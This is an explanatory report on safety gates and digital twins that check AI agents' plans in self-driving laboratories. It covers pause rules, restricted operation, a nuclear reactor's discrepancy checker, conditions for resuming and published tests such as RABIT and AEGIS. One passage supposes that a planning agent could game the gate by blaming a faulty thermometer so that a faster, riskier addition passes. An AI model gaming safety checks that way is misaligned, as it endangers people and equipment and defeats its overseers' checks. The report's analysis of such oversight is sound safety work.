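Suppose the laboratory monitors 20 channels with the higher CUSUM threshold of 8, which gives about 21 false alarms a week. If there is also one real fault a week and it sets off one alarm, then 1 alarm in 22 is real, or about 4.5%. If a pause costs $500 and a missed fault would ruin a $20,000 instrument, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%. The laboratory should then pause at every alarm, even though 21 of the 22 pauses will be unnecessary. If a missed fault would only spoil a $5,000 batch, the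 chance would have to be above 10%, so it is cheaper to keep working while someone investigates.

The calculation assumes that pausing prevents the harm and causes no other harm. If stopping might kill a batch of cells, that expected loss belongs in C. The calculation also leaves out a third option, doing a quick check first. Reading the reactor's thermometer at rest takes a few minutes and may change p enough to make the decision easy.

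The rule is much less reliable for rare, severe harm. If the fault could cause an explosion that the laboratory estimates would cost $10 million, a $500 pause is justified when p is above 1 in 20,000. A few hundred past runs aren't enough to tell whether p is 1 in 10,000, which would justify the pause, or 1 in 100,000, which would not. The $10 million is also a judgement about what an injury or a death is worth, and small changes in either estimate can reverse the decision.

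For hazards like these, a fixed trigger is safer. The reactor's software should stop the feed whenever a confirmed reading leaves the approved range, without first estimating the odds that the alarm is false. The cost rule works better for moderate losses that happen often enough to be counted, such as spoiled plates.

### Running the reactor with an unexplained error

A laboratory can take a middle course between carrying on as normal and stopping by allowing only the operations that would be safe whatever the cause of the error. For the reactor's 2°C error, the three possible causes are a thermometer that reads 2°C high, cooling that is 13% weaker, and a reaction that releases 15% more heat.

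The gate can simulate each plan under all three explanations until a test rules some of them out. It keeps its usual allowance for a further 20% weaker cooling and 10% more heat, and refuses any plan whose simulated temperature goes above 60°C under any explanation. The table gives the worst-case peak temperatures.

| Addition time | Thermometer reads high | Cooling weakened | Heat increased | Decision |
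|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 58.3°C | 61.7°C | 64.0°C | Refuse |
| 13 minutes | 56.3°C | 59.7°C | 61.7°C | Refuse |
| 15 minutes | 52.8°C | 56.2°C | 57.7°C | Allow |

Until the error is explained, the agent must use the 15-minute addition instead of the usual 12-minute one, so it loses three minutes per addition rather than the whole day.

Extra heat or weak cooling causes a larger error on a faster addition, so an error of 2°C at 33°C can grow to more than 5°C near the limit. Adding the observed 2°C to the margin would therefore not be enough. The 13-minute addition would pass, at 56.3 + 2 = 58.3°C, although it could reach 61.7°C if the reaction is releasing more heat.

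This method depends on its list of explanations being complete. If unreacted reagent may also be building up, neither the 15-minute nor the 30-minute addition is clearly safe, so the gate could limit the amount of reagent instead. With 40% of the usual reagent and a start at 20°C, the contents would reach at most 58°C, even if all the reagent reacted at once with no cooling. That limit includes 15% more heat and the usual 10% allowance on top.

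The agent that plans the experiments shouldn't remove explanations from the list. It would benefit from blaming the thermometer, because the 12-minute addition passes only if the thermometer is wrong. An explanation should stay on the list until a test rules it out.

### A discrepancy checker for a nuclear reactor

A team led from North Carolina State University designed an automatic shutdown rule for a much more hazardous system, a nuclear reactor. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020), digital twins advise the reactor's operators after one of its two coolant pumps slows down. One twin estimates the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel, which no sensor measures. Another predicts what would happen if the second pump sped up by various amounts, and the system recommends the best option.

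The twins are neural networks, and their errors grow in situations unlike those in their training data. When a pump slowed faster than in the training runs, the system sometimes predicted a safe temperature for an unsafe case. Those tests did not include the discrepancy checker, a program meant to catch such mistakes by comparing the prediction with what the reactor then does.

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, gave the checker a definite rule. It compares the predicted and actual courses of the core's power and the fuel temperature, and calculates for each

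discrepancy = root-mean-square error / starting value

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. If either discrepancy reaches 10%, the checker sends a command to shut the reactor down. Lin and colleagues chose 10% for the demonstration and did not derive it from a safety analysis.

They tested the system on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a research reactor in Idaho cooled by liquid sodium. In the main demonstration, the checker ran at 100 and 200 seconds. All discrepancies were below 1%, so the reactor kept running. The team then simulated 46 pump failures of different speeds and sizes. The discrepancy exceeded 10% in three of them, and in all three the pump lost all its torque within about ten seconds.

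The largest errors came from the most extreme failures, where a shutdown is most likely to be right, which is encouraging. But a 10% error limit is loose. The fuel normally runs at about 606°C, so a 10% error is about 61°C, and the operating limit of 685°C is 79°C above normal. Averaging the error over the whole run can also hide a short peak. Dividing the largest error by the distance to the operating limit would be a better measure, because it would show how much of the safety margin the error takes up.

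The tests also couldn't reveal some errors. Lin and colleagues trained the twins on data from the same simulator that later stood in for the reactor, so a mistake in the simulator's physics would not have appeared as a discrepancy. The "actual" fuel temperature is an estimate from a neural network, and in a real reactor a drifting sodium thermometer could distort it. The researchers also paused the simulator while the system worked out its recommendation, which isn't possible with a real reactor.

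The rule shuts the reactor down at a discrepancy of 10% but triggers no response below that. Intermediate steps, such as alerting the operators at 3% and withdrawing the system's recommendations at 5%, would give people time to look for the cause.

### Conditions for resuming

Once a laboratory has paused or restricted an operation, there will be pressure to return to normal as soon as the alarm stops. But an alarm can also stop because the fault comes and goes, or because someone has adjusted the twin to match a bad sensor. Four conditions are reasonable before normal work resumes:

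1. Someone has found the cause, and it explains the size and timing of the error.
2. A measurement confirms the repair.
3. The twin correctly predicts a low-risk test run.
4. Where the hazard warrants it, a named person approves the restart.

Suppose deposits in the cooling jacket caused the reactor's 2°C error, and a technician has cleaned the jacket. The laboratory can confirm the repair using the test with an inert liquid and a 50-watt heater. If the cooling is still weak, the liquid will settle 1.5°C higher, almost four times the thermometer's typical error.

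The 30-minute addition is a good test run. The repaired reactor should settle at 33.3°C and an unrepaired one at 35.3°C, so the result can show whether the repair failed. The run is also safe, because even with weak cooling and the usual margin the contents would peak at about 41°C. An hour of idling at 20°C would be even safer, but it would not test the cooling, because working and faulty reactors behave alike under those conditions.

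People may have moved things during the repair, so the software should also check the twin's positions and volumes again and cancel any approvals from before the pause. It should reset the alarm's running sum to zero, or evidence of the old fault could set it off again. The gate can then lift the restrictions in stages, for instance by allowing a few 15-minute additions before the first 12-minute one.

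Approval from a named person is worth the delay when a mistake could injure someone or destroy expensive equipment, but it would be excessive for a misplaced plate. Naming the person makes it clear who is responsible. That person should see the test results as well as the agent's summary.

*Safe-SDL* applies a similar idea to the whole laboratory. It defines six levels of autonomy, from manual control to full independence, and a laboratory drops to a lower level automatically after a safety incident or a breach of its limits. For example, an AI that was working alone within set limits might return to continuous human monitoring. The laboratory can move up again only after someone has found the root cause and verified the correction. This is sensible for real incidents, but a laboratory with 21 false alarms a week would never leave the lower levels if each alarm counted as an incident. The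 laboratory needs a way to record that someone investigated an alarm and found nothing wrong.

Sometimes an error disappears after a restart, every test comes out normal, and nobody finds the cause. The laboratory can then keep the restrictions for a set number of runs and save extra data in case the error returns, but it shouldn't record the fault as repaired.

### Automated recovery

Waiting for a person is slow, especially at night, and many faults are simple enough for software to fix. Automata says about 80% of the errors involving its robotic arms come from misplaced labware. In August 2026 the company demonstrated recovery from such an error using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A robotic arm went to fetch a rack of tubes that wasn't there, which would normally have stopped the run until someone came. The control software passed the problem to Claude, which used cameras on the bench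 to diagnose it and found the rack in a centrifuge. Claude proposed moving the rack to the scanner and repeating the scan. The control software assessed the proposal, replanned the run and carried it out, checking the camera again before continuing.

This sequence meets most of the conditions for resuming. The system found the immediate cause, confirmed the repair with a camera and repeated the failed step. A person's approval would have added little for a rack of tubes. But Automata doesn't explain why the rack was in the centrifuge. Putting it back was enough if a person had left it there by mistake, but if an earlier step had failed, the tubes might have been spun twice or not at all, and a camera image of the rack in the right place wouldn't show that. The software should compare the rack's history with the log before it uses the samples.

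The demonstration comes from Automata, which sells the system and gives no success rate. Camera checks can fail. *From Sensing to Reasoning* tested a range of AI models on laboratory tasks, including checking from images whether equipment was ready and recognising actions that couldn't work. None got more than 80% right overall. Newer models will probably do better, but a system that uses one model both to diagnose a fault and to confirm the repair can make the same mistake twice. A barcode scan or a weight measurement would be a more independent check.

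Automatic restarts also need a limit. The rule in *La Agente Óptima* prevents endless restarts by calling a person when a fault occurs twice in a row. The limit should be stricter for the reactor. Software could safely reconnect a thermometer that had dropped off the network, as long as the feed stayed off until the readings returned and looked plausible. It shouldn't restart the feed by itself after an unexplained rise in temperature, because if its diagnosis were wrong, it would add reagent to a vessel that may already hold too much.

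The software cannot fix some faults. Automata's examples are a liquid-handling deck that was set up wrongly and a room too hot for an incubator to hold its temperature. In such cases the system can identify the cause and call an operator, who then doesn't have to spend the first half hour looking for it.

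## Testing the gate, and what tests have shown so far

A laboratory needs to measure how often a gate is wrong before relying on it. The laboratory can submit plans with known outcomes, introduce faults on purpose, and count the gate's mistakes. Published tests of this kind are few and small, and most concern collisions and misplaced equipment.

### Plans with known outcomes

To test forward prediction, the laboratory submits some plans it knows are safe and others it knows are unsafe. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsafe plans the gate lets through, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe plans it blocks. Both rates matter, because a gate that refused every plan would have no false acceptances.

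The known outcomes can't come from the twin, or the test would only compare the twin with itself. For the invented reactor, the laboratory can again replace the reaction with an inert liquid and an electric heater. A 400-watt heater running for 5 minutes imitates the 5-minute addition and should bring the liquid to 68.7°C. That is above the 60°C limit but harmless, because the vessel contains no reactive mixture.

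Some plans are safe only if the equipment works well, so the laboratory should judge each plan under the worst conditions the gate must allow for. Here, that means turning up the heater by 10% and reducing the flow of cooling water until the cooling is 20% weaker.

Plans close to the limit are the most informative, such as the 11-minute addition, which the gate should refuse, and the 12-minute addition, which it should allow. Under those worst conditions, the 11-minute addition peaks only 0.4°C above the limit. The reactor's thermometer is typically off by that much, so the laboratory would need a better one to confirm that the plan is unsafe.

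A heater can't imitate reagent that builds up and reacts late. To test for that, the laboratory could run the real reaction in a calorimeter, which measures the heat from small samples. The test set should also include plans that the agent proposed, because people who write bad plans for the test may not think of the agent's mistakes. It should include whole series of revisions too, since repeated attempts can lead an agent to a weak spot in the twin.

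### Injected faults

Testing backward reconciliation requires real or simulated faults. Software can subtract 4°C from the thermometer's readings, a technician can partly close the cooling valve, and a changed setting can make the pump deliver 15% too much. For each fault, the laboratory records whether and how quickly an alarm went off, whether the diagnosis was right, and what the system did next. Runs without a fault show how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong.

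Some injected faults never take effect, and a careless tester could count them as faults the system handled well. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two robot-control programs on six simulated tasks. They introduced eight kinds of fault, such as delaying the commands to one arm or releasing an object before the receiver was ready, and checked in the simulator that each fault had happened. Of 74 suitable combinations of task, program and fault, 63 produced valid evidence.

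In 82 of the valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. A laboratory therefore has to score safety separately from success, because a reactor run that spends two minutes above 60°C, for example, may still make a good product.

A fault's effect can depend on when it begins. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a test on a simulated car in which a delay in the accelerator-pedal sensor did no harm during the first 120 seconds, but the same kind of delay caused unacceptable errors in engine speed between 175 and 375 seconds. Similarly, a frozen thermometer matters little while the reactor is idle but could be dangerous at the start of an addition.

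Slow faults need their own tests. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, warns that methods based on prediction error may detect gradual change late, because the error may grow only after the system has changed. A sudden 4°C offset in the reactor's thermometer would be easy to detect. If the offset grew by 0.05°C a day, it would take 80 days to reach 4°C, and a filter that keeps re-estimating the cooling could hide the fault by adjusting its estimate to fit the wrong readings.

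Some faults leave no residual. Aljumaily and colleagues note that false data can evade residual-based detectors if they are consistent with the measurement model. In the reactor, this would happen if the thermometers for the contents and the jacket both read 4°C low. The twin's heat balance depends only on the difference between the two temperatures, so its prediction would match the reading while the contents were 4°C hotter than recorded. A fault test should include cases like this, which only an independent thermometer could reveal.

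Protective features need testing too, because they can make decisions worse. In the building that Saad Saoud simulated, using the median of the last three carbon dioxide readings to reduce the effect of bad data raised the share of wrong ventilation decisions from 2.6% to 6.3%, probably because the median lags behind a changing level. It did not meaningfully improve air quality, energy use or comfort.

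AI can speed up preparing fault tests more easily than running them. For self-driving cars, *FaultGene* (2026) estimates that a language model cuts the preparation time for 20 types of fault from 240 hours to about 3. But 1,000 runs on the car's control hardware still take 200 hours. If each reactor test took 42 minutes, including half an hour of cooling, 300 tests would take almost nine days nonstop.

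### What zero failures can show

Suppose the gate lets through a fraction p of unsafe plans. If the plans are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This approximation is too high for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

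| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

For false acceptance, n is the number of unsafe plans the gate has checked, and ordinary operation may include very few. *Safe-SDL* suggests that a laboratory should typically complete hundreds of operations without an incident before it gets more autonomy. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans are unsafe and the gate misses a fifth of them. Even if every missed plan caused an incident, the chance of completing 300 operations without one would be 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. A laboratory can therefore learn little about the gate from a clean record of that length unless it also tests the gate with plans it knows to be unsafe.

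If a twin always gives the same result for the same plan, running that plan 300 times counts as one test. The test plans also have to resemble the plans the gate will check later. A gate that is right about 300 plans using water could still be wrong about the first plan using a thick polymer.

### When to repeat the tests

The National Academies' report on digital twins concluded that validation must be continual and adapt to changes in the physical system, the model, the data or the decision. For a gate, validation must also adapt to changes in the agent. A new language model may make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, and the false acceptance rate depends on which mistakes reach the gate.

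Many of these repeat tests can be automated. The laboratory can save its test plans with the correct decisions and run them through the gate after each update. If an agent had recalibrated the reactor's twin to match a drifting thermometer, the tests would reveal the mistake because the gate would wrongly allow the 10-minute addition. It would still refuse the 5-minute addition, with a predicted worst-case peak of about 71°C, so a test set containing only obviously bad plans would miss the problem.

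Saved plans can't show that the laboratory itself has changed. After someone moves a robot, replaces a pump or switches solvents, the laboratory has to repeat the physical tests affected by the change.

### PRISM and the closed doors

Hsu and colleagues tested PRISM with six AI models from 2025. Each model had to turn written instructions for PCR, a method of copying DNA, into commands for several robots. Five of the six left out the commands to open the plate reader and the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, before loading a plate. Only GPT-5 got everything right on its first attempt.

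The simulation stopped at each collision and returned a plain-English description of it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake at once and passed on the second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the step that had failed, so they needed a third run. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed on its third run, after introducing new errors.

But Flash-Lite's protocol didn't include a step to peel the seal off the plate before the reading. The simulation didn't check for this because a sealed plate fits into the reader just as well as an open one. A researcher noticed the missing step, and the model then added it.

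Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such errors by reviewing its own work. With the simulation turned off, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that would put two plates in the reader at the same time. The model found that conflict when asked to check its protocol, and then another that its correction had created. After a final review, it declared the protocol ready, but the robots would still have pushed plates into closed devices, and some plates were turned the wrong way for a transfer.

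This is good evidence that a simulation can find errors that a model's own review misses, but it covers one model and one protocol. All six models were right the first time on a second workflow, which involved fewer kinds of robot. Newer models probably forget fewer doors, so a laboratory would need a harder set of plans to measure what the simulation adds today. The test measured how quickly models corrected their errors, not a false acceptance rate. The sealed plate is one clear false acceptance, if the gate's job includes making sure that the experiment works.

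### CoEnv on real robots

PRISM's main comparison was entirely in simulation, but *CoEnv* reports trials on real robots. An AI agent wrote programs for two or three arms and revised them until they worked in the digital twin. The real arms then tried each of five tasks ten times.

They succeeded in 35 of the 50 trials. If the twin's approval counts as a prediction that the task will succeed, it was wrong 30% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Stacking cubes worked in nine of ten trials. Lifting a ball between two arms worked in six of ten, and all four failures came when the arms first touched the ball.

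Ten of the 15 failures came before the first milestone, usually a grasp. Of the 40 trials that got past it, 35 succeeded. Position errors of a few millimetres are a likely reason for many of the early failures, because the robots replayed the planned movements without adjusting them. A check with a camera or force sensor at first contact might therefore help more than a more detailed simulation of the whole task.

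A second version of the system, in which a model chose one movement at a time, succeeded in 25 of 50 trials. Across both versions, the arms did not collide with each other in 100 runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a collision rate as high as about 3%, or 30 collisions a year in a laboratory that makes 1,000 such runs a year.

### RABIT's sixteen bugs

An older test in a chemistry laboratory used deliberate mistakes. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks each command against 11 general rules and a few local ones. One general rule is that an arm can't enter a device whose door is closed. A local rule requires a container to hold a solid before a liquid is added.

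To test dangerous programs, the team at the University of British Columbia built a small copy of a laboratory with two low-precision arms and cardboard or toy versions of the equipment. A collision there costs far less than one with a real dosing machine. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed* describes three procedures for it, including one in which both arms work at the same time.

A colleague played an inexperienced programmer and made 16 unsafe changes to the code, such as deleting a command or entering wrong coordinates. RABIT initially caught 8 of them. It missed a collision between the two arms and didn't allow for the extra length of an arm holding a vial. After the team fixed these and similar gaps, it caught 12. Adding a simulator that checks the arm's whole path raised the total to 13, or 81%.

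The original 50% detection rate is the better guide to how RABIT would handle new bugs, because the team improved RABIT after seeing which bugs it had missed. A fair test of the improved version would need a new set of bugs. Wattoo and colleagues also warn that their figures may not be representative. The results are more encouraging for serious accidents, since the improved version caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment.

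RABIT raised no false alarms, but the simulator added about 2 seconds to each command, compared with 0.03 seconds for the rules alone. Most of the delay came from the simulator's graphical interface, which the team planned to bypass.

RABIT couldn't have detected some of the remaining bugs without more sensors. When the programmer deleted the command to pick up a vial, the arm carried on with an empty gripper, and RABIT couldn't detect this because the gripper had no pressure sensor.

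Setting up the tool also introduced errors. A researcher at the laboratory spent about three hours entering equipment details, and the team spent another four hours finding mistakes in them, including a sign error in a position. A gate with that error could pass every test of its rules and still let a robot arm hit a shelf, so the laboratory has to test the finished installation as well as the software.

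### AEGIS and failed pipetting

RABIT's rules mostly protect equipment. *AEGIS*, a system from July 2026, also checks whether a protocol makes sense as an experiment. It gives a language model the robot's code and 22 rules, such as using a fresh pipette tip before filling a control well that should contain no DNA. During the run, a camera monitors the pipette.

The code check covered 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error. All five language models in the test found all 13. They also found a real error in two of the 11 supposedly correct protocols, which came from the robot manufacturer's official examples. On the other nine, each model raised between one and three false alarms.

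The rules made the check much more selective. Without them, the models still found every planted error, but GPT-4o also flagged 10 of the 11 supposedly correct protocols, and a laboratory would soon stop using a gate that flagged so many.

Each planted error broke a rule on the list, so the test doesn't show how well the system finds errors that no rule covers. Even for errors of the same kind, catching all 13 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 21%.

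Failures during the run were much harder to detect. On recorded images, the camera software found 23 of 36 planted failures, such as a tip that released only part of its liquid, but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. *AEGIS* reports that 79% of the software's alarms were correct, but the share was that high only because most of the test wells had failed. If 1% of wells failed in ordinary work and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 94 would be correct.

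In live use, a vision-language model reviews suspicious wells before the robot pauses. The team ran each planted failure five times, using either this setup or one in which the model reviewed every well after the first few.

| Planted failure | Suspicious wells reviewed | Every well reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 caught | Not tested |
| Partial dispensing, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
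| Partial dispensing, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The results for water are the most worrying, because many laboratory liquids are just as clear. More reviewing didn't help much, since water in a transparent tip is nearly invisible from the side. *AEGIS* suggests photographing the plate from above. Weighing the plate would be another option.

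The robot stopped an average of 13 seconds after a failure. That is soon enough to save most of a plate, but a robot that uses the same tip for several wells may already have contaminated the next one.

### The untested chain from divergence to pause

These tests cover only part of what a gate has to do, and mostly concern closed doors, collisions, missing objects and pipetting. None measured how often a gate accepts a plan that would overheat a reaction, although that is the example *Safe-SDL* uses to explain why gates are needed.

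The second half of the cycle has had even less testing. RABIT compares the expected state of each device with its reported state after every command and stops if they differ. But the 16 bugs used to test it were all changes to the code, so the tests didn't show how well it detects a broken device. *AEGIS* goes further by detecting a failure, naming its type and pausing the robot. But it does this by comparing images with those of normal pipetting, and it doesn't check whether a twin, a sensor or the equipment is at fault.

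Studies outside the laboratory have tested more of the chain, but only in simulation. The discrepancy checker for a nuclear reactor responded to a large error by shutting down, without looking for the cause. Aljumaily and colleagues' program for simulated oil wells chose between causes and then decided what to do. In a single case in a real laboratory, the agent using VERID stopped work and traced a pipetting error by itself.

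*Safe-SDL* describes the whole chain and proposes six measures of safety performance, including the rate of incidents, the share of safe operations wrongly flagged, and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it. None of them covers false acceptance or correct diagnosis, so a laboratory could score well even if its gate missed unsafe plans, as long as the agent rarely proposed any.

A test of the whole chain has to start with a fault and continue until the laboratory is running safely again. For the reactor, testers could make the main thermometer drift until it reads 4°C low, while an independent thermometer records the true temperature. They would record when the alarm went off, whether the system traced the fault to the thermometer, which plans it restricted, and whether anyone recalibrated the twin to the false readings. They would also need runs with weak cooling, extra heat, several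 faults at once, and no fault.

Testing each step separately can make the whole process look more reliable than it is. If a system detects 90% of faults, correctly diagnoses 80% of those and responds properly to 95% of the correctly diagnosed ones, it handles only 68% of all faults. But a wrong diagnosis may do no harm if the system restricts dangerous plans while it investigates. The most important result is therefore whether an unsafe plan reached the hardware, and the rates for individual steps help to explain why it did or didn't.

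### Why data can refute a twin but not certify it

Even a very large set of operating records may not be enough to certify a twin. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a twin correct if it predicts the right distribution of outcomes for every sequence of actions, from essentially any starting state. But each record shows only the outcome of the actions taken, not what other actions would have done in the same situation.

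This matters when the person choosing had information that isn't in the records. Suppose technicians used the reactor's 5-minute addition only with old reagent, which gave off 40% less heat, and nobody recorded the reagent's age. Those runs peaked at 49.2°C. A twin fitted to them would match the data and predict 49.2°C for the next 5-minute addition. Even with the usual allowance for weak cooling and extra heat, its worst case would be 54.8°C, so the gate would allow the plan. But with fresh reagent, the contents would reach 68.7°C. Thousands more such records wouldn't correct the prediction and would make it look more certain.

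Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. Cornish and colleagues use a standard result from causal inference to show that operating data alone can't rule it out, however many records there are. They instead propose looking for cases where the twin must be wrong.

The method puts limits on the average outcome of a plan. Suppose 80% of past runs from a certain starting state used the 10-minute addition, with an average peak of 50°C. Nobody can know what peak that addition would have produced in the other 20%, but it must lie somewhere between 20°C, the starting temperature, and 95°C, the peak with no cooling. Across all the runs, the average for the 10-minute addition must therefore be between:

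- 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44°C
- 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 59°C

If the twin predicts an average of 42°C, it is wrong, whatever the technicians' reasons for their choices. A real test would also allow for random variation between runs. If the twin predicts 54°C, it passes, but it could still be several degrees off. The limits get wider when fewer runs used the plan. If only 10% had used it, the limits would be 23°C and 90.5°C, and almost any twin would pass.

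Cornish and colleagues developed the method for settings such as hospitals, and applied it to a simulator of the human body using records from intensive-care patients. A self-driving laboratory has an advantage because software chooses most of the actions and can record all the information it used. If the choices depend only on recorded information and chance, there is no unmeasured confounding. The laboratory can also choose at random among plans known to be safe. Cornish and colleagues also allow an exception for processes in which the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, which may be a reasonable assumption for some simple physical systems.

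A laboratory can find false acceptances in its own operating records, but hardly ever false refusals, because refused plans don't run. Running some of the refused plans with an inert liquid and a heater would help identify false refusals.

### What standards ask for

Standards and official reports help a laboratory organise its evidence, but they don't set a pass mark for a gate. ISO 23247, the international standard for digital twins in manufacturing, provides a common architecture for connecting equipment to its digital representation. A twin could follow that architecture and still predict temperatures badly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a report on the security and trustworthiness of digital twins. Neither document gives a maximum false acceptance rate for an AI-run laboratory.

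The 2018 V&V 40 standard from ASME, an engineering society, is more useful for deciding how much testing is enough. It covers computer models used for medical devices. Cornish and colleagues describe it as a risk-based framework that considers several kinds of evidence, including the quality of the code and the model's mathematical form. They also note that a large gap remains between such guidelines and a procedure a laboratory could apply directly.

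A risk-based approach would require more testing for more dangerous operations. For a gate that stops a robot from moving a plate to an occupied position, testing 30 unsafe plans without a false acceptance might be enough. The true false-acceptance rate could still be almost 10%, but the worst result is probably a broken plate. For a reaction that could explode, the rate could still be one in 1,000 after 3,000 such tests without a false acceptance, and few laboratories could run that many. They would do better to limit the amount of reagent and fit an independent interlock, so that one wrong decision by the gate can't cause an explosion.
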